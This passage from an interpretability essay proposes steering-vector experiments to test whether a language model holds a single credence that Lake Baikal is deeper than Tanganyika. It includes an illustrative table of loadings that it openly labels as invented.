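To find the quantity, a researcher could record a model's activations with and without a survey showing that Lake Baikal is the deeper lake, and use the difference as the steering vector. Averaging over several differently worded pieces of evidence would reduce the influence of any particular phrase. The researcher would then add the vector in new conversations that don't mention a survey, and ask questions that weren't used to build it. The loadings below are invented, and a negative loading means that "yes" counts against Baikal.

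| Prompt | Loading | Change in log-odds of "yes" if the credence rises by 0.5 | Change if steering only favors "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Lake Baikal deeper than Lake Tanganyika? | 0.8 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Of Baikal and Tanganyika, is Baikal the deeper lake? | 0.4 | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| Will you take a bet that pays out if Baikal is deeper? | 0.6 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Is Lake Tanganyika deeper than Lake Baikal? | −0.8 | −0.40 | +0.40 |

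As before, only the ratios between the changes matter, and steering twice as hard should double all four.

These prompts can't rule out the possibility that steering made the model commit more firmly to whatever it already believed. If the model already leaned towards Baikal, greater commitment could produce the same changes as those in the third column. The researcher therefore also needs to test propositions that the model doubts. Raising its credence in one of these might move the log-odds of "yes" from −1.0 to −0.6, whereas greater commitment would move them further from zero, for instance to −1.4.

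Phase 3 of the March study could not provide this test, because Gemma saw only one wording of the instructions and the answers concerned different propositions. The study of verbal confidence came closer, because the researchers repeated their experiments with a numerical scale instead of named categories and again found that the state at the line break affected the ratings. The next step would be to apply one vector under both formats, and under bets and decisions, and compare the sizes of the effects.

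A model that passed would meet the standards of both coherence and use, but a realist would still have to rule out the possibility that several separate calculations, one for each kind of prompt, produced the result. A steering vector changes thousands of activations at once, so it might push all of these calculations in the same direction. Researchers could check this by steering with smaller parts of the vector. If one part moved only the bets and another only the direct answers, there would be no single credence behind them. A failure would be less conclusive, since the researcher might have picked the wrong direction, as happened with Ying and colleagues' separate probes.
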